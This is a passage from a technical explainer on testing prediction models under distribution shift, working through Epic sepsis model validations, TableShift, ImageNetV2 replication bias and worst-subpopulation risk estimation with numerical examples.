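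2. Freeze the model, including the score above which it raises an alert. If each hospital retrains the model first, the results describe the retraining procedure and not a single model.
3. Before seeing any results, fix the definition of the outcome, the patients who count, and the point in a hospital stay by which the model must have made its prediction.
4. Hold out whole environments. A random split of the hospitals' pooled records would measure only held-out accuracy.
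5. Report each environment's result separately, with its own confidence interval.

Ideally the model also runs silently, so that nobody acts on its scores during the test. An alert may prompt a clinician to order a blood culture, and some definitions of sepsis require one. A model in active use can therefore influence the labels that testers later use to evaluate it.

### Why the number of hospitals matters most

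Suppose a model's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of τ. A tester scores n patients at each of k hospitals and averages the results. If the hospitals are a random sample, the variance of that average is

τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

where σ² is the variance of a single patient's result, about 0.2 for a model that is 73% accurate. Adding patients shrinks only the second term. If τ is 10 percentage points, testing 1,000 patients at each of four hospitals gives a standard error of 5.0 points, and testing 100,000 at each still gives 5.0. Spreading the original 4,000 patients over 40 hospitals reduces it to 1.7.

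A buyer usually cares about a model's performance at one new hospital, not its average across hospitals. If nothing distinguishes the new hospital from the k already tested, it is as likely as any of them to have the worst result, so the chance that the model does worse there than at all k is 1/(k + 1). That chance is 20% after four hospitals, and reducing it to 5% takes 19, however many patients each one supplies.

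Even data from many hospitals may not isolate the effect of one mechanism. Suppose the vendor finds a hospital that tests everyone and where 73% of patients are sick. The rule labels them all sick and is right about 73% of them, the same accuracy as at the first hospital, so the vendor would see no loss. Yet universal testing lowers accuracy by 23 points when half the patients are sick, and a higher share of sick patients does not lower it under the old testing policy. If every hospital that tests everyone also has an unusually high share of sick patients, adding more of these hospitals will not separate the effect of the testing policy from the effect of that higher share.

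A better comparison is often the same hospital before and after a policy change, since the laboratory and most of the staff stay the same. Other things, such as the season, still change. A second hospital that kept its old policy over the same months gives some idea of how much the model's accuracy would have changed without the policy change.

### TableShift, a benchmark of named shifts

A benchmark applies this kind of test to many prediction tasks at once. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 tasks from public records and surveys. Each task has a yes-or-no outcome and a named characteristic that differs between source and target. They define the shift gap as

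accuracy on the target − accuracy on the source

with both measured on cases that the model did not see in training. The table shows six of the tasks. The model in each case is the better of two standard methods that combine many decision trees.

| Outcome to predict | What differs | Shift gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student's next answer is correct | School | −34.49 | 1.1 |
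| A borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | −22.58 | 2.9 |
| A patient develops sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | −6.05 | 0.1 |
| A diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.94 | 0.2 |
| A person voted in a presidential election | Region | −2.58 | 1.6 |
| An employed adult earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.25 | 0.2 |

This format is useful because it shows what changed, how much accuracy the model lost and how precise the estimate is. The voting gap, for example, is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, although Gardner and colleagues required a statistically significant gap for inclusion. That requirement excludes datasets where models did not lose significant accuracy, so the benchmark can't show how often models fail under shift in general.

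When the source of admission changes, patients' age, illness and treatment may all change with it, so naming the characteristic that differs does not identify the mechanism behind the shift. Gardner and colleagues say that nearly all real shifts are an unknown mixture of changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X). Across the 15 tasks and 19 training methods, source accuracy and the change in the outcome's distribution together accounted for 99% of the variation in target accuracy. But the methods designed for label shift did not remove the accuracy gaps, and no method consistently beat the ordinary ones.

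### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

The sepsis model that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off in April 2020 shows how much a validation result depends on how the outcome is defined. Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

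*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. Pick one patient with the disease and one without, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the first has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

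AUC = Pr(score of sick > score of healthy) + ½ Pr(scores equal)

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If the "sick if tested" rule gives tested patients a score of 1 and the rest 0, its AUC is 0.73 under the old policy. Under universal testing, every patient scores 1, so every pair is tied and the AUC falls to 0.5.

The AUC stays the same if only the share of sick patients changes, but it falls if the healthy patients start to look more like the sick ones. The AUC also doesn't depend on a hospital's alert threshold, so it can't show how many cases the hospital will miss. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

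Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the results differed from Epic's because of how the company had defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not consider the company's analysis wrong.

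The fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of a new hospital, later years, a different definition of sepsis and stricter timing. It shows that Michigan could not rely on Epic's figures for its own purposes, but not how much of the fall came from a mechanism shift. Measuring that would require testing the model on data from Michigan and the original three health systems under the same rules.

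*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of timing. Using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, the researchers changed only which of the model's predictions they counted. They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out anything clinicians had ordered.

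| Predictions that count | AUC of Epic's model | AUC of comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Those before the criteria and before any order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Every row uses the same model, hospital, years and definition of sepsis, yet the AUC ranges from strong to slightly worse than chance. The last row matters most for early warning, because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria.

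Between the last two rows, the comparison model's AUC dropped by 0.09, so prediction is harder early in a stay, when the record contains less. The AUC of Epic's model dropped by 0.15. Kamran and colleagues think the difference may come from inputs that reflect clinicians' judgement. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the data encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally. If so, Epic's model, which hundreds of hospitals used, has the same weakness as the "sick if tested" rule.

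### Nine hospitals, then four health systems

A later study examined why the model did better at some hospitals than at others, using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions, and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

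That is plausible, but the sample size for comparing hospitals is nine. The three characteristics are probably also correlated, since a hospital that treats many cancer patients is likely to see more infections and more patients with several conditions. The study gives a buyer with very sick patients good reason to expect a lower AUC, but it cannot show which characteristic is responsible.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each.

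| Health system | Encounters | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC (95% interval) | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 39% | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 44% | 0.85 (0.85–0.86) | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 72% | 0.90 (0.90–0.91) | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 60% | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 35 |

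Each interval is at most 0.02 wide, while the AUCs span 0.10. The spread between systems matters more to a hospital elsewhere. If the four systems were a random sample and true AUCs followed a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for a fifth system's AUC would run from 0.71 to the maximum of 1. Testing ten times as many patients at the same four systems would hardly narrow that interval, but testing twenty systems with the same spread would narrow it to between 0.77 and 0.97.

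The alert thresholds vary even more. The threshold that catches 60% of cases is 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

Wong and colleagues offer several explanations for the spread. Sepsis that starts before a patient arrives may be easier to detect than sepsis that develops in hospital. The two systems with the lowest AUCs were also specialist referral centres with higher sepsis rates and longer stays. The second version also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up from 10% of sepsis cases at Emory to 30% at Michigan, so the groups studied differed somewhat even though the systems shared a protocol. Four systems are too few to determine the relative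 importance of these explanations.

Each system had also tuned the second version to its own records, so this tests Epic's procedure rather than one frozen model. The first version is closer to a frozen model because its coefficients are fixed, and its AUC on the same encounters ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version did better at every site and varied less between sites, which is some evidence for local tuning. But the two versions also differ in other ways, and nobody ran the second one without tuning.

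### One model under three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, came closer to the ideal procedure. They trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on records from Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, froze it, and ran it silently on 198,494 later encounters. They then scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis.

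| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing the sepsis definition changed the AUC by 0.09, almost as much as moving between the four health systems did. A hospital that compared its own SEP-1 result with another's Adult Sepsis Event result could easily mistake the effect of the definition for a shift.

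Which patients were counted had a larger effect. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and many of those patients were presumably easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. Including them raises the AUC without making the model better at ranking patients on a ward.

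Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' timing test on the second version, counting only predictions made before clinical recognition. When the cutoff was the first lactate order, the Sepsis-3 AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. When it was the order for blood cultures or antibiotics, the AUC fell slightly or not at all. Their conclusion that the second version shows no significant loss on this test is therefore too broad.

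These results make averages of published validations hard to interpret. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* finds that Epic's tools did worse in outside validations than in the company's own figures, and that results varied widely. The review's average AUC for the sepsis model was 0.65, according to TechTarget. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's first version. The lower figure matches Kamran and colleagues' result under their strictest timing rule, and the upper one matches a validation that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes. Much of the range may therefore reflect differences in scoring rather than between hospitals.

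### A drop that came largely from the test

Sometimes the way researchers assemble the new data causes a drop in performance. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2 to check whether image models would do as well on new photographs as on the original test set. They took pictures from the same website, Flickr, and from around the same years, and hired annotators to check them under the original instructions. The models' accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%.

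Writing P for the distribution behind the old test set and Q for the one behind the new, they split the drop into three parts:

drop = [accuracy on old test set − accuracy under P] + [accuracy under P − accuracy under Q] + [accuracy under Q − accuracy on new test set]

The last part, sampling variation, was too small to matter, because with 10,000 new images a 95% interval extends at most one point either way. The first part would be large if developers had tuned their models to the old test set over the years. Newer models would then have gained little on the new images, but they gained about 1.1 points there for every point on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the middle part was responsible and that the new images were slightly harder.

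They had tried to prevent this by matching the two sets on selection frequency. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who select it when shown a grid of images and asked which ones belong to a class, such as "goldfish". Images with a low frequency tend to be confusing or wrongly labelled, and models get more of them wrong. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images had to come from that range.

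Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself had made the new images harder.

1. Every image has a true selection frequency s, the share of all possible annotators who would select it. Researchers see only an estimate ŝ, based on about ten annotators. The estimate is right on average but noisy for any one image.
2. The two pools differ before any matching. The makers of ImageNet had already removed most doubtful images, so true frequencies in ImageNet are mostly high. The new Flickr candidates included many images with low ones.
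3. Take one image from each pool with the same estimate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each true value is proportional to p(s) × p(ŝ | s), where p(s) is how common that value is in the pool. Low values are more common in the Flickr pool, so the Flickr image is more likely to owe its good estimate to luck.
4. Matching on ŝ therefore selects Flickr images whose true frequencies are, on average, lower than those of the ImageNet images they match.
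5. The original estimates cannot reveal the problem, because the researchers used them to make the two sets look alike.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. About one in a thousand fair coins will land heads ten times in a row. If we keep only those coins, they match the rigged ones on these ten flips, but almost all of them would land tails at least once in another ten.

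They also give a simple mathematical model. In one version, true selection frequencies average 0.5 in the Flickr pool and 0.6 in ImageNet. Matching on the votes of n annotators produces a mixture in which a share n/(n + 4) of the new images follows ImageNet's distribution and the rest follows Flickr's. With ten annotators, 29% of the new images still follow the Flickr distribution, and the average frequency is 0.57 instead of 0.60. With 40 annotators, the Flickr share falls to 9%, but collecting more images does not reduce the bias.

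To measure the real bias, the researchers showed each image to 40 new annotators without indicating which dataset it came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%, which put the new set slightly ahead. The new annotators had passed stricter screening, which may explain why both figures rose. But the bias also appeared in the original votes. When the researchers chose images by five annotators' votes and checked them against the remaining annotators' votes, they found that the first group had overestimated selection frequencies by 2 to 3 percentage points.

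Engstrom and colleagues then used importance weighting to give ImageNetV2 the same distribution of selection frequencies as ImageNet. Before weighting, the accuracy gap averaged 11.7 ± 1.0 points across models. Weighting by the 40 new votes, which are still noisy, reduced it to 5.7 points. A standard correction for that noise gave a gap of 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5. By this last estimate, the difference in selection frequency accounts for the other 8.1 points of the original gap.

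The exact figure depends on that model, but all three estimates leave less than half of the original gap. The remainder might be a real shift, tuning to the old test set, or further bias, such as from some annotators selecting more images than others. The correction also weakens Recht and colleagues' argument about tuning. Before it, newer models gained 1.13 points on the new images for each point they gained on the old ones. After it, they gained 1.01 ± 0.09, which is not clearly above 1.

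The models are less accurate on ImageNetV2, but the new images were wrongly assumed to be as easy as the old ones. The same error can occur when a hospital study matches patients from two hospitals on a single blood-pressure reading, or when a comparison of language models matches old and new questions on a rough difficulty rating. If patients at the second hospital are sicker overall, those with matching readings will tend to be sicker than their readings indicate.

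### Checking that a drop is real

Before blaming the model, the tester should check the labels. Suppose a fraction e of the target's labels are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy a will then appear to have an accuracy of

a − e(2a − 1)

With a = 73% and e = 10%, this is 68.4%. Labelling errors alone would use up nearly all the five-point loss the hospital was willing to tolerate.

Label errors are worse when they depend on the mechanism under test. Suppose the first hospital records every untested patient as healthy. Among its 1,000 patients, the rule wrongly classifies 135 untested sick people as healthy, but the records count these predictions as correct. Its accuracy therefore appears to be 86.5% when it is actually 73%. When the hospital starts testing everyone, the labels become correct and accuracy is 50%. Accuracy appears to fall by 36.5 points, but the true drop is 23. Wong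 and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, since their definition of sepsis leaves out patients who never received cultures and antibiotics.

Testers can address this by measuring the labels again, independently of the readings that selected the cases or defined the outcome. In a hospital, clinicians can review a random sample of charts from both environments without knowing the model's scores. Testers should also rescore the source data using the target's definition, timing and patient group. If the drop in performance disappears, the difference in scoring rules caused it.

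Any drop that remains may still be only because the target's cases are harder for any model. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts in real data, gives the example of a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to detect, so a model trained in Europe might do worse in North America even if it had learned nothing specific to Europe.

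The solution is a comparison model trained on target data. Let f_P be the model trained on the source and f_Q one trained on the target, and write A_P and A_Q for accuracy under each distribution. Then

A_P(f_P) − A_Q(f_P) = [A_P(f_P) − A_Q(f_Q)] + [A_Q(f_Q) − A_Q(f_P)]

The first bracket measures how much harder the target is than the source. The second compares two models on the same target cases and measures how much worse the original model does because it learned from the source.

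For a fair comparison, f_Q needs about as much training data as f_P, and the tester must score it on target cases it has not seen. Few testers have enough labelled target cases for this, so *WILDS* often replaces part of the source training data with target data and keeps the total about the same. This may underestimate the performance achievable on the target, because the model has to fit both distributions. Even so, the mixed model scored 63.3% on the wheat images from the target regions, while the model trained only on the source scored 49.6%. The difficulty of the target images cannot explain the 13.7-point difference, since both models were tested on the same target distribution.

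The comparison also depends on which inputs the comparison model f_Q may use. At the hospital that starts testing everyone, a model that uses only the test order cannot exceed 50%, because every patient now has the same value. All 23 points would then count as greater difficulty. If f_Q can also use the lab values, it reaches 69%, and the 23 points split into 4 for difficulty and 19 for the original rule's reliance on the old policy. The comparison model should therefore have every input that the hospital could realistically supply.

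The hospital can use the split to decide what to do next. If the second bracket is large, retraining or replacing the model should help, and it is worth finding out which mechanism caused the loss. If the first bracket is large, a model retrained on the same inputs will do little better, so the hospital needs more informative measurements or has to accept lower accuracy.

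## Searching one dataset for the worst subpopulation

A hospital that is still deciding whether to test everyone has no data from the new policy, and there may be no similar hospital that has tried it. Its own records are still some help. Clinicians ordered tests for 27% of healthy patients under the old policy, so a tester can use those patients' records to see how a model treats healthy people with test orders. The tester can keep a larger share of some groups of patients than of others, so that the records resemble those of a hospital with a different policy, and then score the model on the patients who remain.

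Subbaswamy and colleagues developed a way to find the selection on which the model does worst, within limits that the tester sets.

### Choosing whom to keep

As before, the distribution of the immutable variables, Z, stays fixed, while that of the mutable variables, W, may change given Z. The tester also chooses a proportion of patients to keep, written 1 − α. Let μ(W, Z) be the model's expected loss on patients with particular values of W and Z, and keep(W, Z) the share of those patients who stay in the selection. The worst-case risk is

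R_α = max over keep of E[ keep(W, Z) × μ(W, Z) ] / (1 − α)

subject to E[ keep(W, Z) | Z ] = 1 − α for every value of Z

The condition keeps the distribution of Z fixed because the selection retains the same proportion of patients at every value of Z. The selection must also depend only on W and Z, which keeps the other mechanisms unchanged. Without that restriction, a tester could select only the 31% of tested patients whom the lab-value rule misclassifies and conclude that the rule's accuracy might fall to zero. A hospital's patients would all be like this only if its laboratory reported low values for the sick and high values for the healthy.

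For the "sick if tested" rule, Z is disease status and W is the test order. Among 1,000 patients, the rule misclassifies the 135 of 500 sick patients who had no test and the 135 of 500 healthy patients who did. If the tester keeps half of each group, the worst selection of 250 contains all 135 errors and 115 patients the rule classifies correctly, so accuracy is 115/250, or 46%. If the tester keeps a proportion of 0.27, the worst selection contains only errors, and accuracy is zero.

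| Proportion kept | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| 84% | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| 54% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 46% | 54% | 46% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, clinicians are only slightly less selective, but the loss already reaches the five points that the hospital was willing to tolerate.

The worst-case accuracy depends heavily on what the tester puts in Z. If Z is empty and W is the test order, the selection can produce only covariate shifts. These don't lower the rule's accuracy, so its worst-case accuracy is 73% at every proportion.

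### Worst cases that no hospital would adopt

When the subpopulation is less than 54% of the dataset, the worst selection describes a hospital that tests healthy people more often than sick ones. At 27%, the hospital tests all of the healthy people and none of the sick. Thams and colleagues object that a tester could easily choose such a proportion without noticing this. In this example, a subpopulation of 20%, which sounds reasonable, allows every possible policy for ordering tests, including testing only healthy people.

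Choosing a larger proportion does not solve the problem. Keeping a proportion 1 − α means that no combination of W and Z can become more than 1/(1 − α) times as common. Universal testing, the policy the hospital is considering, raises the share of healthy patients with a test from 27% to 100%, a 3.7-fold increase, so the method allows it only at proportions of 27% or less. At 27%, the worst case is a different policy, under which accuracy is zero, compared with 50% under universal testing.

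Thams and colleagues prefer to describe the change with a few adjustable parameters, which lets clinicians rule out implausible policies, but they regard this approach and the search for the worst subpopulation as complementary. Searching for the worst subpopulation is useful when nobody yet knows which changes might harm performance, if the tester looks at the selected patients as well as the accuracy.

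### Estimating the worst case

The search over all possible selections looks difficult, but it reduces to finding one threshold for each value of Z. Among patients with the same Z, the worst selection keeps those with the highest expected loss. If η(Z) is the cutoff that leaves a proportion 1 − α at the top, then

R_α = E[ (μ(W, Z) − η(Z))₊ / (1 − α) + η(Z) ]

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the dual form of the problem. For sick patients under the hospital's rule, μ is 1 without a test and 0 with one. When the tester keeps half of them, the cutoff is 0 and the formula gives 0.27/0.5, an error rate of 54%, as before.

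The tester has to estimate both μ and η from the data. If Z and W take only a few values, averages within each group are enough. If the variables include age or a long medical history, the tester needs a flexible machine-learning model, and putting its estimates directly into the formula gives a biased answer.

One source of bias is regularization, which pulls a model's estimates towards the average to stop it from fitting noise. Suppose it moves the estimated loss for sick patients a tenth of the way to their mean of 0.27. The estimate then falls from 1 to 0.927 for untested patients and rises from 0 to 0.027 for tested patients, and the formula gives an error rate of 51.3% when the true worst case is 54%. Noise can instead make the error rate too high. If the true loss is 27% for everyone but the model estimates 32% for a random half of patients and 22% for the rest, the selection consists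 of the overestimated half and the formula gives 32%. More data reduce both problems, but a flexible model's estimates often improve slowly as data are added, so the bias can remain large compared with the standard error.

Subbaswamy and colleagues correct for this by checking the estimates against actual losses on patients who played no part in fitting them.

1. Divide the evaluation patients into several parts. The researchers used ten.
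2. Set one part aside. On the others, fit a model μ̂ that predicts the loss from W and Z.
3. On those same patients, fit the cutoff η̂(Z) by quantile regression, a method that estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average.
4. In the part set aside, select each patient for whom μ̂ is greater than η̂.
5. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then average the following quantity over all patients, where "selected" is 1 or 0:

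η̂ + (μ̂ − η̂)₊ / (1 − α) + selected × (loss − μ̂) / (1 − α)

The first two terms are the biased estimate, and the last is the correction. The correction adds 2.7 percentage points in the example with regularization, which restores the 54%, and subtracts five points in the example with noise, which restores the 27%. If μ̂ ranks patients wrongly, the result still reflects actual losses, but in a group that is not quite the worst one.

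The researchers prove that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N patients, even if the errors of μ̂ and η̂ shrink more slowly, as long as they shrink faster than N^(−1/3). The tester can then calculate an ordinary confidence interval. When W takes only a few values, many patients tie at the cutoff, as the 365 sick patients with a test do here. Adding a tiny random number to each μ̂ breaks the ties and introduces a bias no larger than the largest number added.

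### A sepsis model at two hospitals

The researchers tried the method on a sepsis model built from 278,947 emergency department encounters at one hospital (Hospital A), 2.1% of which involved sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the rest. Its inputs included vital signs, demographics, laboratory results and whether the patient had each test. To represent a change in ordering policy, they put test orders in W and sepsis status, age and sex in Z.

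As the proportion of patients selected fell, the model's worst-case accuracy fell and the share of selected patients with a test rose, from 11% in the full sample to 23% at a proportion of 0.39. Hospital B, in the same network, also had a test-ordering rate of 23%, mainly because its clinicians ordered more lactate tests. The researchers therefore expected the model's accuracy there to be at least as high as the worst-case estimate at 0.39. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy at Hospital B was roughly equal to that estimate and well within the 95% confidence interval.

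This result is encouraging, but the researchers needed Hospital B's ordering rate to choose the proportion, so they did not predict its accuracy from Hospital A's data alone. Matching the overall rate also does not guarantee that the method considered Hospital B's policy. At a proportion of 0.39, no group's testing rate can rise more than 2.6-fold. If Hospital B tested some group three times as often as Hospital A did, the estimate would not be a lower limit on accuracy at Hospital B.

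The method held the rate of sepsis fixed, but sepsis was a third more common at Hospital B, at 2.8% of 96,574 encounters. A model that never predicted sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at Hospital A and 97.2% at Hospital B, even with no change in test ordering. The researchers describe the deterioration from doubling the ordering rate as small, so the extra sepsis could account for part of it. The comparison is good evidence that the estimate was about right for a moderate shift between similar hospitals, but it did not test the estimates at much smaller proportions.

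Subbaswamy and colleagues also used the method to compare models. They trained a second random forest to be robust to test ordering by giving each training patient a weight of one divided by the probability of the ordering decision made for that patient. In the hospital example, each of the 135 untested sick patients would get a weight of 1/0.27 and each of the 365 tested ones a weight of 1/0.73, so each group would count as 500 patients. The tested and untested healthy patients would also count equally, so whether a test was ordered would no longer indicate who is sick.

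Each model was scored on its own worst subsample. The robust model's advantage over the original model grew as the subsample became a smaller proportion of the evaluation sample, but the difference was statistically significant only at proportions of 0.1 or less. A subsample of that proportion has at most 1,000 patients, and about 21 of those 1,000 had sepsis. The result supports the weighting method for large changes in ordering, but it does not show that a hospital expecting a modest change would benefit from it.

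In smaller worst-case subsamples, having sepsis was less correlated with being tested. The researchers conclude from this that the original model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, which a regulator could state on a warning label. The rule "sick if tested" has the same weakness, and Epic's model seems to as well.

Their conclusion about safety is less convincing. They argue that the original model is safe relative to standard care because it was more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside warning score, on every worst-case subsample. But the method holds the share of patients with sepsis fixed, so a model that never predicted sepsis would have the same accuracy, 97.9%, on every subsample. For a rare disease, the tester should repeat the search with a loss that gives missed cases more weight.

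### How small a shift does the damage?

The same calculations can find the smallest shift that produces an unacceptable result. In the table above, the hospital rule's accuracy falls to 50% once the tester is allowed to discard 46% of each group.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler's s-value, the largest exp(−D_KL(Q‖P)) among distributions Q that make a parameter zero, seems to require a search over every possible distribution. But when the parameter is the mean of some quantity A, the search is over a single number λ:

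s = min over λ of E_P[ exp(λA) ]

To apply this to a model's error rate, let A be the loss minus 0.5, so that its mean is zero when the model is right half the time. For the hospital's rule, the expression to minimize is 0.73e^(−λ/2) + 0.27e^(λ/2), and its minimum is 2√(0.73 × 0.27), or 0.888. This equals exp(−0.119), matching the divergence of 0.119 calculated earlier for random testing. The new distribution gives each misclassified patient 2.7 times the weight of a correctly classified one. The s-value of 0.888 is far above the warning level of 0.6.

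Gupta and Rothenhäusler acknowledge that allowing every aspect of the data to change can be very conservative, so they also define a directional s-value, which allows only the distribution of chosen variables E to change. The formula is the same, except that A is replaced by its average given E. In the first of Anscombe's data sets, the slope's s-value falls from 0.465 to 0 when only the distribution of the inputs may change, because no change of that kind would bring the slope to zero.

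In the directional version, the choice of E has to match the change the tester is worried about. If E is the test order alone, which again allows only covariate shifts, the hospital rule's s-value is 0, which suggests perfect stability. If E also includes disease status, the s-value is 0.888 again, but the share of sick patients may then change too, whereas the worst-subsample method can hold that share fixed.

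Directional s-values can also show which variables to measure in the target population. Gupta and Rothenhäusler analysed a randomized trial of 722 people in an American employment programme of the 1970s. The programme raised average earnings by an estimated $820, with a standard error of $492. This estimate was most sensitive to the participants' age, education and previous earnings. They then split the participants into two groups that earlier work had distinguished. The estimated effect was a gain of $1,637 in the first group and a loss of $848 in the second. They combined the second group with some people from the first, and treated the rest of the first group as the target. Reweighting the combined sample to match the target's averages on those three variables brought the estimated effect closer to the target's, and required only those three averages from the target.

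### Changing the records as well as their weights

The s-value and the worst-subsample method both reweight existing records. Blanchet and colleagues also let a record's values change. Given records z₁, …, zₙ, their criterion chooses altered records z′ᵢ and weights wᵢ to

minimize (1/n) × Σᵢ [ θ₁ × wᵢ × d(zᵢ, z′ᵢ) + θ₂ × φ(wᵢ) ]

subject to (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢ × loss(z′ᵢ) ≥ r and (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

The threshold r is the level of risk that the user will not accept. The distance d is the squared change in the inputs, and it is infinite if the outcome changes. The function φ penalizes changing a record's weight from 1; one choice is φ(w) = w log w − w + 1. With this φ, if θ₁ is infinite, only the weights can change, and the minimum is θ₂ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the hospital's rule and an error rate of 50%, the minimum is 0.119 × θ₂.

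With 0/1 loss and a finite θ₁, the smallest change that creates an error moves a case just past the point where the model's prediction changes. Cases near that point move a short distance, and distant ones stay where they are. For example, if a sick patient has a lab value of 0.1, a small change in that value is enough to make the lab-value rule predict "healthy".

Blanchet and colleagues tested the criterion on a neural network that predicts whether a Californian earns more than $50,000, using 2,000 people for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training and with tilted training, which puts extra weight on people with high losses. They fixed 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ at 5, so lowering the penalty for altering either values or weights raised the penalty for altering the other. Both alternatives were clearly more stable than ordinary training. Adversarial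 training did better when the penalty for altering values was low, and tilted training did better when the penalty for altering weights was low.

This shows that the criterion can distinguish the two kinds of robustness, and that a developer can change the ranking of methods by changing θ₁ and θ₂. But the experiment used an extreme threshold, r = 3.0. The loss was cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 5%. Giving each of two possible answers a probability of 50% produces a loss of only 0.69. A model would be useless long before its loss reached 3.0, so the ranking could be different at a threshold that a user might choose.

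They also applied the criterion to one feature at a time, this time with an error rate of 40% as the threshold. An indicator for American Indian was among the features the network was most sensitive to. The network was 82% accurate overall but 72% accurate for the racial group on which it did worst. Adversarial training raised the worst group's accuracy more when it altered only this indicator than when it altered all the racial features. The criterion had therefore helped find a problem that could not be seen in the overall accuracy. The size of the gap is less certain, because the lowest accuracy among several groups tends to be low partly by chance. If a group had 50 members, an accuracy of 72% would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

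### What one dataset cannot supply

Reweighting a dataset can change how often an event occurs only if the event appears in the data at least once. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. A model can even look stable because the data lack the cases it would get wrong. If it makes no errors on its evaluation sample, its worst-case accuracy is 100% for subpopulations of any size, however different the next hospital is.

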